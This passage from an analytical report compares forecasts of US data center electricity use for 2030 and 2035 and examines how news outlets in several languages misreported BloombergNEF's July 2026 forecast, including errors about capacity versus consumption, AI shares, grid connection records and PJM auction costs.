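| Rhodium baseline, September 2025 | Share of generation | 10% | 480† | 10%† |
| Rhodium high growth, April 2026 | Share of generation | 14% | 710† | 15%† |
| International Energy Agency, early 2025 | All electricity used | about 430 TWh | 430 | 9.4%† |
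| Bank of America, 2026 | Five-year growth in load | 125 GW | | |
| Utilities' filings, 2025 | Five-year growth in data center load | about 90 GW | | |

451 Research's forecast is 55% above BNEF's in gigawatts, and a gap remains when the forecasts are compared as percentages. BNEF's published figure is about 12%, close to Berkeley Lab's 11.8% and the 13% in EPRI's medium scenario. 451 Research is not among the published percentages, but its latest forecast converts to 19% to 22%.

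The other three forecasts agree fairly well. They calculate data centers' share of US electricity use from different national totals, about 5,500 TWh for Berkeley Lab and roughly 4,400 to 4,850 TWh for EPRI. With the same consumption outside data centers, the shares range from 12% to 13.5%. Units also explain part of the difference between BNEF and Berkeley Lab, since Berkeley Lab's forecast is 25% higher than BNEF's in capacity but only 15% higher in energy.

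### Forecasts for 2035

Berkeley Lab, EPRI and 451 Research don't publish comparable forecasts for 2035. The table includes BNEF's two earlier editions because so few other comparable forecasts exist. The EIA rows are rough estimates based on the EIA's figures for 2025 and 2050, adjusted to cover whole data centers.

| Forecast | Published figure for 2035 | TWh | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
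| BNEF base case, July 2026 | 194 GW, about 20% | 1,090† | 20% |
| BNEF, December 2025 | 106 GW | 640† | 13%† |
| BNEF, April 2025 | 78 GW, 8.6% | 430† | 9%† |
| Rhodium baseline | 12% of generation | 630† | 13%† |
| Rhodium high growth | 18% of generation | 1,010† | 19%† |
| McKinsey, slower growth after 2030 | 149 GW | 1,090† | 20%† |
| McKinsey, constant growth | 270 GW | 1,970† | 31%† |
| EIA Counterfactual Baseline | | 280–370† | 6–8%† |
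| EIA High Electricity Demand | | 370–600† | 8–12%† |

The forecasts diverge more in 2035 than in 2030. Among BNEF, Rhodium and McKinsey, which cover both years, the highest figure is 1.5 times the lowest in 2030 and 3.1 times the lowest in 2035. Most of that increase comes from McKinsey's constant-growth case, which continues 23% annual growth for another five years. Without it, the 2035 ratio falls to 1.7.

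BNEF's own forecasts have changed by more than that. Its July 2026 edition implies about 2.5 times as much consumption in 2035 as the edition it published 15 months earlier.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from BNEF's base case for 2030 and changes one input in each row. BNEF's 12% share implies about 55% utilization, and the other rows use the same rate except where utilization is the input that changes.

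| Change | Capacity | TWh | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 GW | 566 | 12.0% |
| Start from 64.4 GW in 2025 and add the same gigawatts | 135 GW | 650 | 13.5% |
| Start from 64.4 GW and grow at the same rate | 162 GW | 776 | 15.7% |
| Count only the electricity used by servers | 118 GW | 371 | 8.2% |
| Leave out sites the grid can't connect in time | 97 GW | 465 | 10.1% |
| Use EPRI's low completion rates | 80 GW | 381 | 8.4% |
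| Use EPRI's medium completion rates | 127 GW | 609 | 12.8% |
| Use EPRI's high completion rates | 175 GW | 837 | 16.8% |
| Lower utilization to 50% | 118 GW | 517 | 11.1% |
| Raise utilization to 69% | 118 GW | 713 | 14.7% |
| No growth in consumption outside data centers | 118 GW | 566 | 12.5% |
| Use a national total of 5,500 TWh | 118 GW | 566 | 10.3% |
| Use BNEF's December 2025 forecast | 78 GW | 372 | 8.2% |

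Completion rates matter most because forecasters disagree so widely about them. Moving from EPRI's low rates to its high ones adds 456 TWh, more than twice the effect of raising utilization from 50% to 69%. If every input were equally uncertain, utilization would matter more. Raising utilization by a tenth increases consumption by 10%, while the same change in the completion rate increases it by only 6%, because completion rates don't affect existing data centers.

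The rows can't be added together. BNEF's December forecast differs from its July one partly because it started from a lower estimate of existing capacity.

### The starting level

Estimates of existing capacity in 2024 differ by about a factor of two. Utility Dive cites 25 GW from the power equipment company Bloom Energy, BNEF's April 2025 report gives almost 35 GW, and 451 Research's growth rates imply about 51.5 GW. For 2025, BNEF estimates 47 GW and 451 Research estimates 64.4 GW.

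The effect of this difference on the 65 GW gap between the BNEF and 451 Research forecasts for 2030 depends on whether it stays constant or grows. If BNEF simply missed 17.4 GW of existing data centers, including them would add 17.4 GW to its 2030 forecast and close 27% of the gap. If 451 Research counts every site more generously, including new ones, the difference would grow with the industry. Counting the same way would then raise BNEF's forecast to 162 GW and close about two-thirds of the gap.

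State figures suggest that BNEF and 451 Research disagree more about the older markets of the East and Midwest than about Texas, where cryptocurrency mining is more common. S&P Global reports that 451 Research forecasts 16.6 GW for Virginia in 2026, up 27.7% from 2025, and 5.3 GW for Ohio, up more than 50%. The two states therefore had about 16 GW combined in 2025. BNEF gives the same amount for all of PJM, which also includes large data center markets in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In Texas, the two firms differ by only about 12%.

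Most starting estimates are much closer in energy terms. EPRI puts data centers at 4% to 5% of US electricity in 2024, with a midpoint of 4.5%, and BNEF puts them at 5.9% in 2025. Most of the difference between 4.5% and 5.9% is a year's growth. Smith and colleagues estimate that consumption grew by 22% between those years, which would bring Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh to 234 TWh, or 5.6% of the 2025 total, compared with about 248 TWh for BNEF. 451 Research is again the exception, since its 366 TWh would be 8.7%.

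### What each forecast counts

The largest difference in definition is whether a forecast counts whole data centers or only their servers, which matters mainly for comparisons with EIA. Servers use about two-thirds of data center electricity in Berkeley Lab's 2030 projection. At that share, counting only servers would cut BNEF's 566 TWh to about 371 TWh.

If BNEF's 118 GW leaves out cooling, the data centers would need about 135 GW in total. The energy estimate would stay at 566 TWh because it comes from BNEF's published share.

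Cryptocurrency mining probably explains little of the spread in energy estimates. EPRI includes it and Berkeley Lab doesn't, yet EPRI's estimate for 2024 is 177 to 192 TWh and Berkeley Lab's is 192 TWh. Mining could matter more in some states, and other differences between the two methods may partly hide its effect.

On-site generation makes the gap between BNEF and 451 Research harder to explain. If the grid connected 10 GW of data centers a year, it would supply 50 GW of the 71 GW that BNEF expects to open over five years, and the other 21 GW would need its own power. 451 Research leaves out sites that run entirely on their own plants. If all 21 GW stayed off the grid, excluding it would lower BNEF's forecast to 97 GW, and 451 Research's forecast would be 86 GW higher than BNEF's instead of 65 GW higher.

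Excluding on-site power has a larger effect in 2035, when the 48 GW of on-site gas plants in BNEF's base case would equal a quarter of its total capacity.

### Completion rates

The growth in BNEF's base case by 2030 equals 28% of its pipeline of about 250 GW. The calculation above divides that pipeline into 10% under construction, 20% in advanced planning and 70% in early planning. With that split, EPRI's low, medium and high rates would bring 13%, 32% and 51% of the pipeline into operation by 2030, so BNEF's 28% is slightly below the medium result.

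The mix of stages is an assumption, because BNEF hasn't published one for the whole country. It resembles the mix in Texas, where more than 70% of the capacity BNEF tracks is at an early stage. Each 10% of the pipeline that opens by 2030 adds 25 GW of capacity and about 120 TWh of annual consumption.

A completion rate also means little without the list of projects it applies to. Wade (2026), in *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion*, reports on a study that counted 183 GW of proposed data centers with signed construction or power-supply deals and about 600 GW still looking for electricity. (The 183 GW is unrelated to 451 Research's forecast.) The two groups total about three times BNEF's pipeline. At a 28% completion rate, they would yield about 220 GW of new data centers, compared with 71 GW from BNEF's list. A forecaster who leaves weak proposals off the list can use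 a much higher rate and reach the same total.

Completion rates matter even more for 2035 than for 2030, because data centers that open after 2025 make up 76% of BNEF's capacity in 2035, compared with 60% in 2030. BNEF similarly said in its December report that early-stage projects have the greatest effect on the last years of the forecast because an average project takes seven years to open, according to a TechCrunch article reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035* (2025).

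### Utilization and the national total

Climateer Investing reports that BNEF's December edition had utilization rising from 59% to 69% by 2035. The 59% supports the estimate of about 60% for 2025 based on the July figures. If BNEF still expects 69% in 2035, data centers with 194 GW of capacity would use about 1,170 TWh that year, slightly more than the 1,090 TWh in the table.

The April 2025 forecast by Kou and Limandibhratha provides another check. Its average draw for data centers and their 8.6% share of demand in 2035 imply national consumption of about 5,000 TWh, including about 4,560 TWh outside data centers. If BNEF still expects 4,560 TWh outside data centers, its new 20% share would mean that data centers use about 1,140 TWh, at 67% utilization. BNEF's actual forecast of data center energy use in 2035 is therefore probably between 1,100 and 1,200 TWh.

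Forecasts of national electricity consumption also differ widely. According to Wilson and colleagues, utilities and grid operators expect total US consumption to rise by 32% by 2030, an average of 5.7% a year. EIA's long-term cases project growth of 0.9% to 1.6% a year through 2050, according to an extract published by REGlobal.

Even so, the national total affects the share less than completion rates do. The two alternatives in the table give BNEF shares of 10.3% and 12.5%, while EPRI's completion rates give shares from 8.4% to 16.8%.

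### Whether BNEF is in the middle

Utility Dive reported BNEF's claim that its forecast is in the middle of a range of estimates spanning about 100 GW. The claim is hard to check because BNEF's public summary doesn't list those estimates. If 451 Research's 183 GW is the highest, the lowest would be about 83 GW, close to the 81 GW in McKinsey's slowest scenario. The midpoint would be 133 GW, which is 15 GW above BNEF's forecast.

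BNEF ranks somewhat lower when forecasts are compared by energy use. Its 566 TWh is the second-lowest of six current central forecasts, above Rhodium's baseline and below EPRI's medium scenario and the forecasts from Berkeley Lab, McKinsey and 451 Research. At 60% utilization, BNEF's capacity would use 620 TWh, near the top of the range for EPRI's medium scenario. Smith and colleagues place their estimate of 649 TWh in the upper middle of industry forecasts. BNEF's description is fair, but its base case is probably in the lower half. The 100 GW range likely combines installed capacity with peak draw, which would make the forecasts seem further apart than they are.

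In December 2025, BNEF's forecast was on the low side. Marshall (2025), in *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*, wrote that the firm tended to be more conservative than the federal government and other analysts, and Axios agreed. Utility Dive took the opposite view but noted that few other forecasts extended to 2035. BNEF's 106 GW for that year looked large next to Bloom Energy's estimate of 25 GW in 2024.

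In September 2025, 451 Research forecast that power demand would reach 108 GW in 2028, according to S&P Global's *Data center grid-power demand to rise 22% in 2025, nearly triple*. BNEF expected demand to reach about the same level in 2035, seven years later. Different definitions could account for some of that gap, but not most of it.

BNEF's forecast for 2030 has risen from 58% of 451 Research's in late 2025 to 64% now. The gap between them has still widened, from about 57 to 65 gigawatts, because both firms raised their forecasts.

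### Why the forecasts keep rising

| Forecast | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNEF, 2030 | 78 GW, December 2025 | 118 GW, July 2026 | +52% |
| 451 Research, 2030 | 117 GW, June 2025 | 183 GW, April 2026 | +56% |
| EPRI, 2030 | 4.6–9.1%, May 2024 | 9–17%, February 2026 | about double |
| Berkeley Lab, 2028 | 325–580 TWh, December 2024 | 464 TWh, June 2026 | +3% from the midpoint |

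The 2024 EPRI range comes from S&P Global. EPRI's new low scenario is almost as high as the highest scenario in that edition. EPRI's own figure of about 60% is probably measured against its later 2024 edition.

Part of these increases reflects better information about existing data centers. BNEF found 6.5 GW more capacity in 2025 than it had forecast, and 451 Research found 6.4 GW more. Adding those amounts to the earlier 2030 forecasts would account for 16% of BNEF's increase and 10% of 451 Research's. Raising the earlier forecasts by the same percentage as the 2025 errors would account for about 31% and 20%. Most of the increase in both forecasts therefore comes from changed expectations about future construction.

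Spending offers a way to gauge growth without relying on project announcements. Latitude Media reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion in 2026. In December, Axios cited a Barclays estimate that those four companies and Oracle would spend roughly $390 billion in 2025. These totals cover more than US data centers, and higher chip prices could raise them without increasing electricity use. But companies that have committed that much money are more likely to finish their projects than developers that have only announced theirs.

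The forecasters also share much of their information. BNEF, EPRI and 451 Research follow the same developers' announcements. McKinsey uses 451 Research's project data for its regional forecast, and Rhodium created its high-growth scenario after other organizations raised their estimates. Even Berkeley Lab, whose forecast depends mainly on equipment shipments, acknowledges S&P Global as a source of input data. If many announced projects are never built, several forecasts could be too high at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

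Berkeley Lab's results suggest that announcements have grown faster than forecasts of electricity use. Its projection for 2028 barely changed between editions, though partly because changes to its inputs offset each other. Smith and colleagues also slightly lowered their estimates of past consumption, mainly because market researchers reduced their counts of AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024. At about the same time, BNEF and 451 Research were finding more capacity than expected. Both results could be right if some of the additional capacity stood partly empty.

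In August, EIA lowered its outlook for Texas electricity demand after the governor's order on data centers, McDonnell reported in Semafor. A forecast based on a list of projects may take longer to adjust, because developers can abandon a proposal without announcing it.

### Berkeley Lab's 2016 projection

In 2016, the best-known US forecast, from Berkeley Lab, projected too little growth. It estimated that data centers had used about 70 TWh in 2014 and would use 73 TWh in 2020, an increase of only 4%. Growth had been similarly slow since 2010 because servers were becoming more efficient and companies were moving work from small server rooms to large data centers that needed less electricity for cooling.

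Berkeley Lab's 2016 projection was accurate at first. Smith and colleagues report that later estimates put consumption at roughly 60 to 80 TWh around 2017 and 150 to 200 TWh by 2023. The projection ended in 2020. Extending its slow growth to 2024 would give about 75 TWh, while Berkeley Lab now estimates that data centers used 192 TWh that year.

AI explains only part of the change. The number of servers in use rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, of which only 4.2 million were AI servers. The number of other servers grew by more than 60%. Power demand grew slowly in the early 2010s because efficiency gains kept pace with demand for computing, but those gains later fell behind.

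The 2016 projection used the same general method as Berkeley Lab's current one. It drew on detailed data about existing machines but was too low because what companies bought changed several years later. Today's forecasts could be too high if AI companies buy fewer chips than expected or find ways to do the same work with much less power. BNEF's forecast runs to 2035, so such a change could come at any time in the next nine years, a much longer period than chip makers' current orders cover.

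## How the press reported the forecast in July and August 2026

Bloomberg and TechCrunch covered BNEF's forecast on July 21, 2026, the day it came out, and many other sites repeated their figures over the next two days. Some articles treated installed capacity as electricity use, and some attributed all data center demand to AI. Outlets contradicted each other on how fast the grid can connect data centers and on what data centers cost other customers in PJM.

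### How the figures spread

TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) links to the original Bloomberg and TechCrunch stories. The Bloomberg link includes the words "on track to suck up a fifth of US power use", and the TechCrunch link includes "expected to use 4x more electricity". Everything else here about those two stories comes from outlets that cited them, so an error could have come from the original stories or from those outlets' accounts.

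Lloyd Arnold of BNEF told Bloomberg that one-fifth of US electricity would go to data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. The same remark appears in Oladimeji (2026), *US Data Center Power Demand Could Reach 194GW by 2035*, on the data center site Baxtel, and in *AI Could Consume 20% of U.S. Electricity by 2035, BloombergNEF Reports*, on CarbonCredits.com. A Chinese version appears in 卜, *AI数据中心电力需求激增，美国2035年或消耗全国20%用电量*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

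Other outlets relied on TechCrunch. Two name it as a source: IT之家's *彭博预计到2035年，美国数据中心用电量将增至目前4倍* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home, and InternetUA's *До 2035 року дата-центри у США споживатимуть в 4 рази більше електроенергії* (2026), from Ukraine. Three more give the same figures without naming it: ITdaily; 钟's *数据中心用电量预计2035年翻四倍* (2026), on the Chinese site IT168; and 中财网's *数据中心用电2035年激增4倍占美电力五分之一* (2026), from a Chinese financial site.

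A few reporters drew directly on BNEF's analysts. Utility Dive covered their discussion of the forecast on July 22, as did Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*. Heatmap interviewed BNEF's Mark Daly for *Data Centers Will Use Enough Electricity to Power Every U.S. Household*.

| Article | Main figure | Other forecasts | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
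| Utility Dive | 42 GW between two scenarios | S&P, Bank of America | Range of estimates, BNEF's error for 2025 |
| Heatmap | 194 GW | EPRI | Range of estimates, local opposition |
| Inside Climate News | 194 GW, 20% | Range only | Range of estimates, inexperienced developers |
| Tom's Hardware | 20%, 194 GW | EPRI, S&P, Gartner | Speculative projects |
| TechSpot | 20% | None | A "slim chance" of an AI bust |
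| 卜, Wallstreetcn | 20%, 194 GW | None | Moratoriums and grid limits |
| Oladimeji, Baxtel | 194 GW | Bank of America | None beyond "could" |
| *AI Could Consume 20% of U.S. Electricity by 2035, BloombergNEF Reports* | 20% | Department of Energy | None beyond "could" |
| ITdaily | One-fifth | Mentioned, not named | None beyond "could" |
| IT之家, IT Home | Four times | Mentioned, not named | Forecast may be too low |
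| InternetUA | Four times | EPRI, S&P | Forecast may be too low |
| 钟, IT168 | Four times | EPRI, S&P | None |
| 中财网 | Four times | Mentioned, not named | None |

Only the three outlets with direct access to BNEF reported that estimates for 2030 differ by about 100 GW. The sample is small and includes many technology sites, so it can't show how the press as a whole covered the forecast.

### Installed capacity reported as electricity use

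BNEF's 194 GW figure is for installed capacity, but Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that "usage will rocket to 194 gigawatts", and Inside Climate News called the figure an estimate of "data center electricity demand".

Heatmap wrote that 194 GW would be enough for 150 million homes, or roughly every US household. This would be true only if data centers ran near full capacity all year. At a constant 194 GW, they would use about 1,700 TWh a year, enough for 162 million homes at average household use in 2025.

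Heatmap also reported BNEF's forecast that average demand will reach 120 GW in 2035, or about 1,050 TWh a year, enough for about 100 million homes. The article attributed this demand to AI workloads, but the figure must cover all data centers, because 1,050 TWh is 20% of a plausible national total of about 5,260 TWh. An average of 120 GW implies 62% utilization in 2035. Because the figure comes from the July forecast, it is better evidence of what BNEF expects than the estimate of 1,100 to 1,200 TWh based on earlier editions.

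One press report made a similar comparison with nuclear power, saying that 194 GW would require the output of nearly 200 conventional 1 GW plants. An average draw of 120 GW would require about 120 such plants running constantly.

BNEF's own wording may have added to the confusion. Its summary describes the 194 GW as capacity but also refers to the data center "demand" that the grid has connected. Utility Dive reported that BNEF's Nathalie Limandibhratha put US data center demand in 2025 at almost 50 GW. That is close to the 47 GW of installed capacity, but BNEF's 5.9% share implies an average draw of about 28 GW.

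### All data centers reported as AI

Several headlines attributed the whole 20% to AI. ITdaily wrote that "AI data centers" could consume a fifth of US power, while CarbonCredits.com wrote just "AI". Gerke's *Massiver Strombedarf*, on the German site Hardwareluxx, referred to "KI-Infrastruktur" (AI infrastructure). 钟's headline described AI computing as devouring a fifth of the country's electricity.

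BloombergNEF expects AI to account for more than half of data center capacity. Tom's Hardware and the articles based on TechCrunch reported the share as about half or nearly half. The reason for the difference is unclear, but neither figure supports the headlines.

AI would consume about 10% of US electricity in 2035 if it had half the data center capacity and used it as heavily as other data centers used theirs, and about 14% if it had 55% of the capacity and ran at 80% utilization. ITdaily and 钟 both explained further down in their articles that only about half the capacity would be for AI, but a reader who saw only the headline would miss this.

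### "On track", "up to" and "four times"

Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both wrote that data centers were "on track" to use 20% of US electricity, which makes the forecast sound more certain than it is. BNEF's base case requires either faster grid connections or a large amount of on-site gas generation, most of which nobody has started building. Oladimeji understated the forecast by writing that data centers could need "up to 194GW". That figure is BNEF's main forecast, and its AI chip scenario is higher.

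Whether "four times" is correct depends on what it describes.

| Measure | 2025 | 2035 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 47 GW | 194 GW | 4.1 times |
| Annual consumption | about 248 TWh | about 1,050 TWh | 4.2 times |
| Share of US electricity | 5.9% | 20% | 3.4 times |

IT之家 correctly wrote that consumption would rise to four times its present level. InternetUA instead applied the fourfold increase to data centers' share of US electricity, writing that they would use about 20%, "four times more" than now, implying a current share of 5%. Heatmap gives a 5% share for 2025, but that figure comes from the International Energy Agency, not BNEF.

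"Rising to four times" and "rising by four times" also mean different things. In the text from 中财网, consumption rises to four times the current level, but in its headline and in the text by 钟, it surges by four times. Taken literally, an increase of four times would bring consumption to about 1,240 TWh, nearly 20% more than BNEF's average draw implies.

### Regional and worldwide figures

Heatmap reported BNEF's 2035 shares for PJM (34%) and ERCOT (22%) as current ones, writing that data centers "already comprise nearly a third" of PJM's consumption. The current PJM share can't be that high, because the region's 16 GW of data centers would use only 140 TWh even at full power all year. That is 16% of the roughly 860 TWh of total consumption that PJM's load forecast implies for 2026.

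TechSpot attributed BloombergNEF's forecast for PJM to PJM itself and described it as more than a third of the operator's "capacity". IT之家, 钟 and 中财网 similarly turned the Texas figure into 22% of generating capacity. Data centers run day and night, so their share of annual consumption can be larger than the share of generating capacity needed to supply them at the peak.

News outlets also differed on what the worldwide figure of 1,935 TWh meant. IT之家 and ITdaily described it as additional consumption by 2033, while TechSpot reported it as the total that all data centers could require. It is probably an increase, since it is consistent with the capacity added in BNEF's AI chip scenario.

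BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), published in November, projects that worldwide data center consumption will almost quadruple to 2,354 TWh by 2035. This doesn't settle the question, because consumption of 1,935 TWh in 2033 could grow to that level at about 10% a year, and the November forecast may use a different scenario.

### Three figures for the grid's record year

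Tom's Hardware reported that the US grid had never connected more than 7.1 GW of data centers in a year. It said that matching that record every year until 2035 would leave a shortfall of 19 GW, even with on-site gas. 卜 gave the same shortfall but put the record at 71 GW. BNEF's own summary puts the record at 10 GW and the need for on-site gas at 48 GW.

All three start from the same base case, in which capacity grows by 147 GW in ten years.

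| | BNEF's summary | Tom's Hardware | 卜 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record connections in one year | 10 GW | 7.1 GW | 71 GW |
| Connected in ten years at that rate | 100 GW | 71 GW | 710 GW |
| Growth the grid can't connect | 47 GW | 76 GW | None |
| On-site gas | 48 GW needed | 57 GW implied | |
| Published shortfall after on-site gas | None given | 19 GW | 19 GW |

The 71 GW figure cannot be an annual record, since the whole country had only 47 GW of data centers at the end of 2025. It would also leave no shortfall. Either someone dropped the decimal point from 7.1, or 71 GW is the total for ten years at 7.1 GW a year.

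The gap between 7.1 GW and 10 GW is harder to explain. The 10 GW may be installed capacity and the 7.1 GW the demand it adds, which would mean that data centers draw 71% of their capacity. PJM assumes almost the same rate for new data centers. But this wouldn't explain the shortfall. At 71%, the 147 GW of new capacity would add about 104 GW of demand. Ten years of connections at 7.1 GW a year would meet 71 GW of that. With a 19 GW shortfall, on-site gas would have to cover the remaining 14 GW, far less than the 48 GW in BNEF's summary.

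If 7.1 GW measures capacity, the calculation requires 57 GW of on-site gas. BNEF had matched about 69 GW of planned gas plants to an opening date. Excluding about a sixth of that as backup or canceled projects would leave roughly 57 GW, which is plausible, but BNEF hasn't published such a calculation.

BNEF may also have revised its estimate of the record, but there is no sign of a public correction. Copies of its summary from July 29 and from September both give 10 GW and 48 GW, and neither Tom's Hardware nor 卜 carries a correction. Until BNEF explains the difference, its own published figures are the better ones to cite.

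Whether there is a shortfall depends on which record is used. With 57 GW of on-site gas, the grid would have to connect 9 GW a year to meet the base case. A rate of 7.1 GW a year would leave a shortfall of 19 GW, while a rate of 10 GW a year would leave a surplus of 10 GW. The 48 GW figure is how much on-site gas developers need to build, whereas the 19 GW is how much data center capacity would still lack power after they had built it.

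Oladimeji described BNEF's 19 GW shortfall as a possible national "generation gap", then cited Bank of America's estimate that the country needs more than 230 GW of new generating capacity. The two figures aren't comparable because the bank's estimate covers power plants for all customers over five years, while the shortfall covers only data centers and depends on grid connections.

### The 38% of PJM's capacity auction

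The articles based on TechCrunch also disagreed about PJM's July 2026 capacity auction, which covers the year beginning in mid-2028. IT之家 wrote that data centers accounted for 38% of the auction's costs. 钟 wrote that they made up 38% of the load bid into it, and InternetUA wrote that they created over a third of demand for new capacity.

Joseph Bowring, whose firm Monitoring Analytics is PJM's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion in charges, or 38%. He put their share of charges over the last four auctions at $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%.

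A 38% share of load would be implausibly high. PJM (2026) announced that the auction had secured 138,318 MW, and 38% of that is about 53 GW. Data center capacity in PJM was about 16 GW at the end of 2025, so it would have to more than triple in about two and a half years.

The cost share is larger than the load share because new demand can raise the price that every customer pays. If an auction without data centers would buy 90 GW at $50 per kilowatt, it would cost $4.5 billion. If data centers add 10 GW and push the price to $75, the total rises to $7.5 billion. Data centers are then 10% of the load, but the $3 billion they add is 40% of the cost. Monitoring Analytics counts the effect of both existing and forecast data centers, and customers can pay more because of forecast sites that never open.

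The 38% is therefore not the share of the bill that data centers pay. Homes and other businesses pay much of the extra cost, which is why Bowring wants a separate auction for data centers that don't arrange their own power. IT之家's wording is close to the original but doesn't make this clear.

Tom's Hardware reported that PJM's market monitor had attributed a 75.5% rise in PJM's power costs directly to data centers. A rise of that size would make up 43% of the new total. Utility Dive later reported from the monitor's review of the first half of 2026 that data centers had accounted for 9% of the wholesale price through the capacity market, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour. That figure leaves out their effect on energy and transmission prices, and the two figures may cover different periods. Even so, those other effects would have to be very large for data centers to explain the whole increase. IT之家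 was more careful and attributed a 76% rise in prices to supply that hadn't kept up with demand.

### What the more detailed articles added

Utility Dive opened with the 42 GW gap between BNEF's two scenarios for 2030, which it said was more than four times New York City's peak load. The gap showed that the new forecast depended heavily on its method. The article also reported that BNEF's last forecast had underestimated capacity in 2025, with the largest error in Texas. It mistakenly described the 207 GW of added AI capacity as total demand.

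Heatmap put the AI chip scenario at 229 GW in 2035, a figure that isn't in BNEF's public summary. The year is probably wrong. BNEF's base case is 194 GW in 2035, so a total of 229 GW would mean that the gap between the scenarios had shrunk from 63 GW in 2033 to 35 GW. The figure fits 2033 much better, because the published gaps imply a total of at least 227 GW that year.

Heatmap's article helps to check BNEF's claim that its forecast is in the middle of other estimates. It gives EPRI's 56 GW as the lowest estimate for 2030 that BNEF cited. If the estimates spanned 100 GW, with 451 Research's 183 GW at the top, the lowest would be 83 GW, well above EPRI's figure. The midpoint between 56 GW and 183 GW is 120 GW, almost exactly BNEF's forecast. But EPRI's figure leaves out cooling, which makes the bottom of the range look lower than it should. Heatmap also called the 56 GW new capacity, although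 in EPRI's study it is the total. Daly described BNEF's forecast to Heatmap as "middle-of-the-road to bearish".

Tom's Hardware said less about BNEF's method but warned that much of the increase came from projects that had entered the pipeline without starting construction. It also cited Gartner, a research firm that expects data centers worldwide to use 565 TWh in 2026, up 26% from the previous year. That implies about 450 TWh in 2025, somewhat below BNEF's 500 TWh.

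### Criticism of the forecast

Inside Climate News criticized the forecast most directly. In its weekly clean energy column on July 23, it called it "insane" for data centers to have such a large share of projected growth in electricity use. It noted for comparison that all industry used 25.7% of US electricity in 2025. It gave three reasons to doubt the forecast: AI companies haven't shown that they can earn enough to cover their costs, voters dislike data centers, and the country will struggle to add enough power plants and transmission lines.

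The financial argument is the most serious challenge to BNEF's method because BNEF relies on past completion rates, which wouldn't reflect a sudden loss of funding for AI companies. The column's example was a report that OpenAI would miss its advertising revenue target by about 90%. One missed target is weak evidence of such a loss, especially since it covers only one source of one company's revenue.

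The objection about power supply is weaker, because BNEF already allows for energy constraints in its base case. That allowance may be too small, but the column offered no alternative estimate.

The evidence on public opposition is mixed. Limandibhratha said at the July 22 briefing that opposition was not yet a major factor, with 20 data centers canceled so far in 2026 and many more going ahead. But the number of cancellations is a poor guide to the capacity lost, because 20 data centers would total 1 GW if each were 50 MW, or 20 GW, about 8% of BNEF's pipeline, if each were 1 GW.

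Marc Conte, an economist at Fordham University, told Inside Climate News that communities were recognizing costs that developers had ignored, which could delay AI's expansion in ways the companies hadn't predicted. He didn't estimate how long the delay could be. In Heatmap, Daly also acknowledged that local opposition could restrict construction more than BNEF's model assumes.

The August articles in this comparison covered related news, including the pause in Texas and the costs in PJM, but none reexamined BNEF's July forecast.
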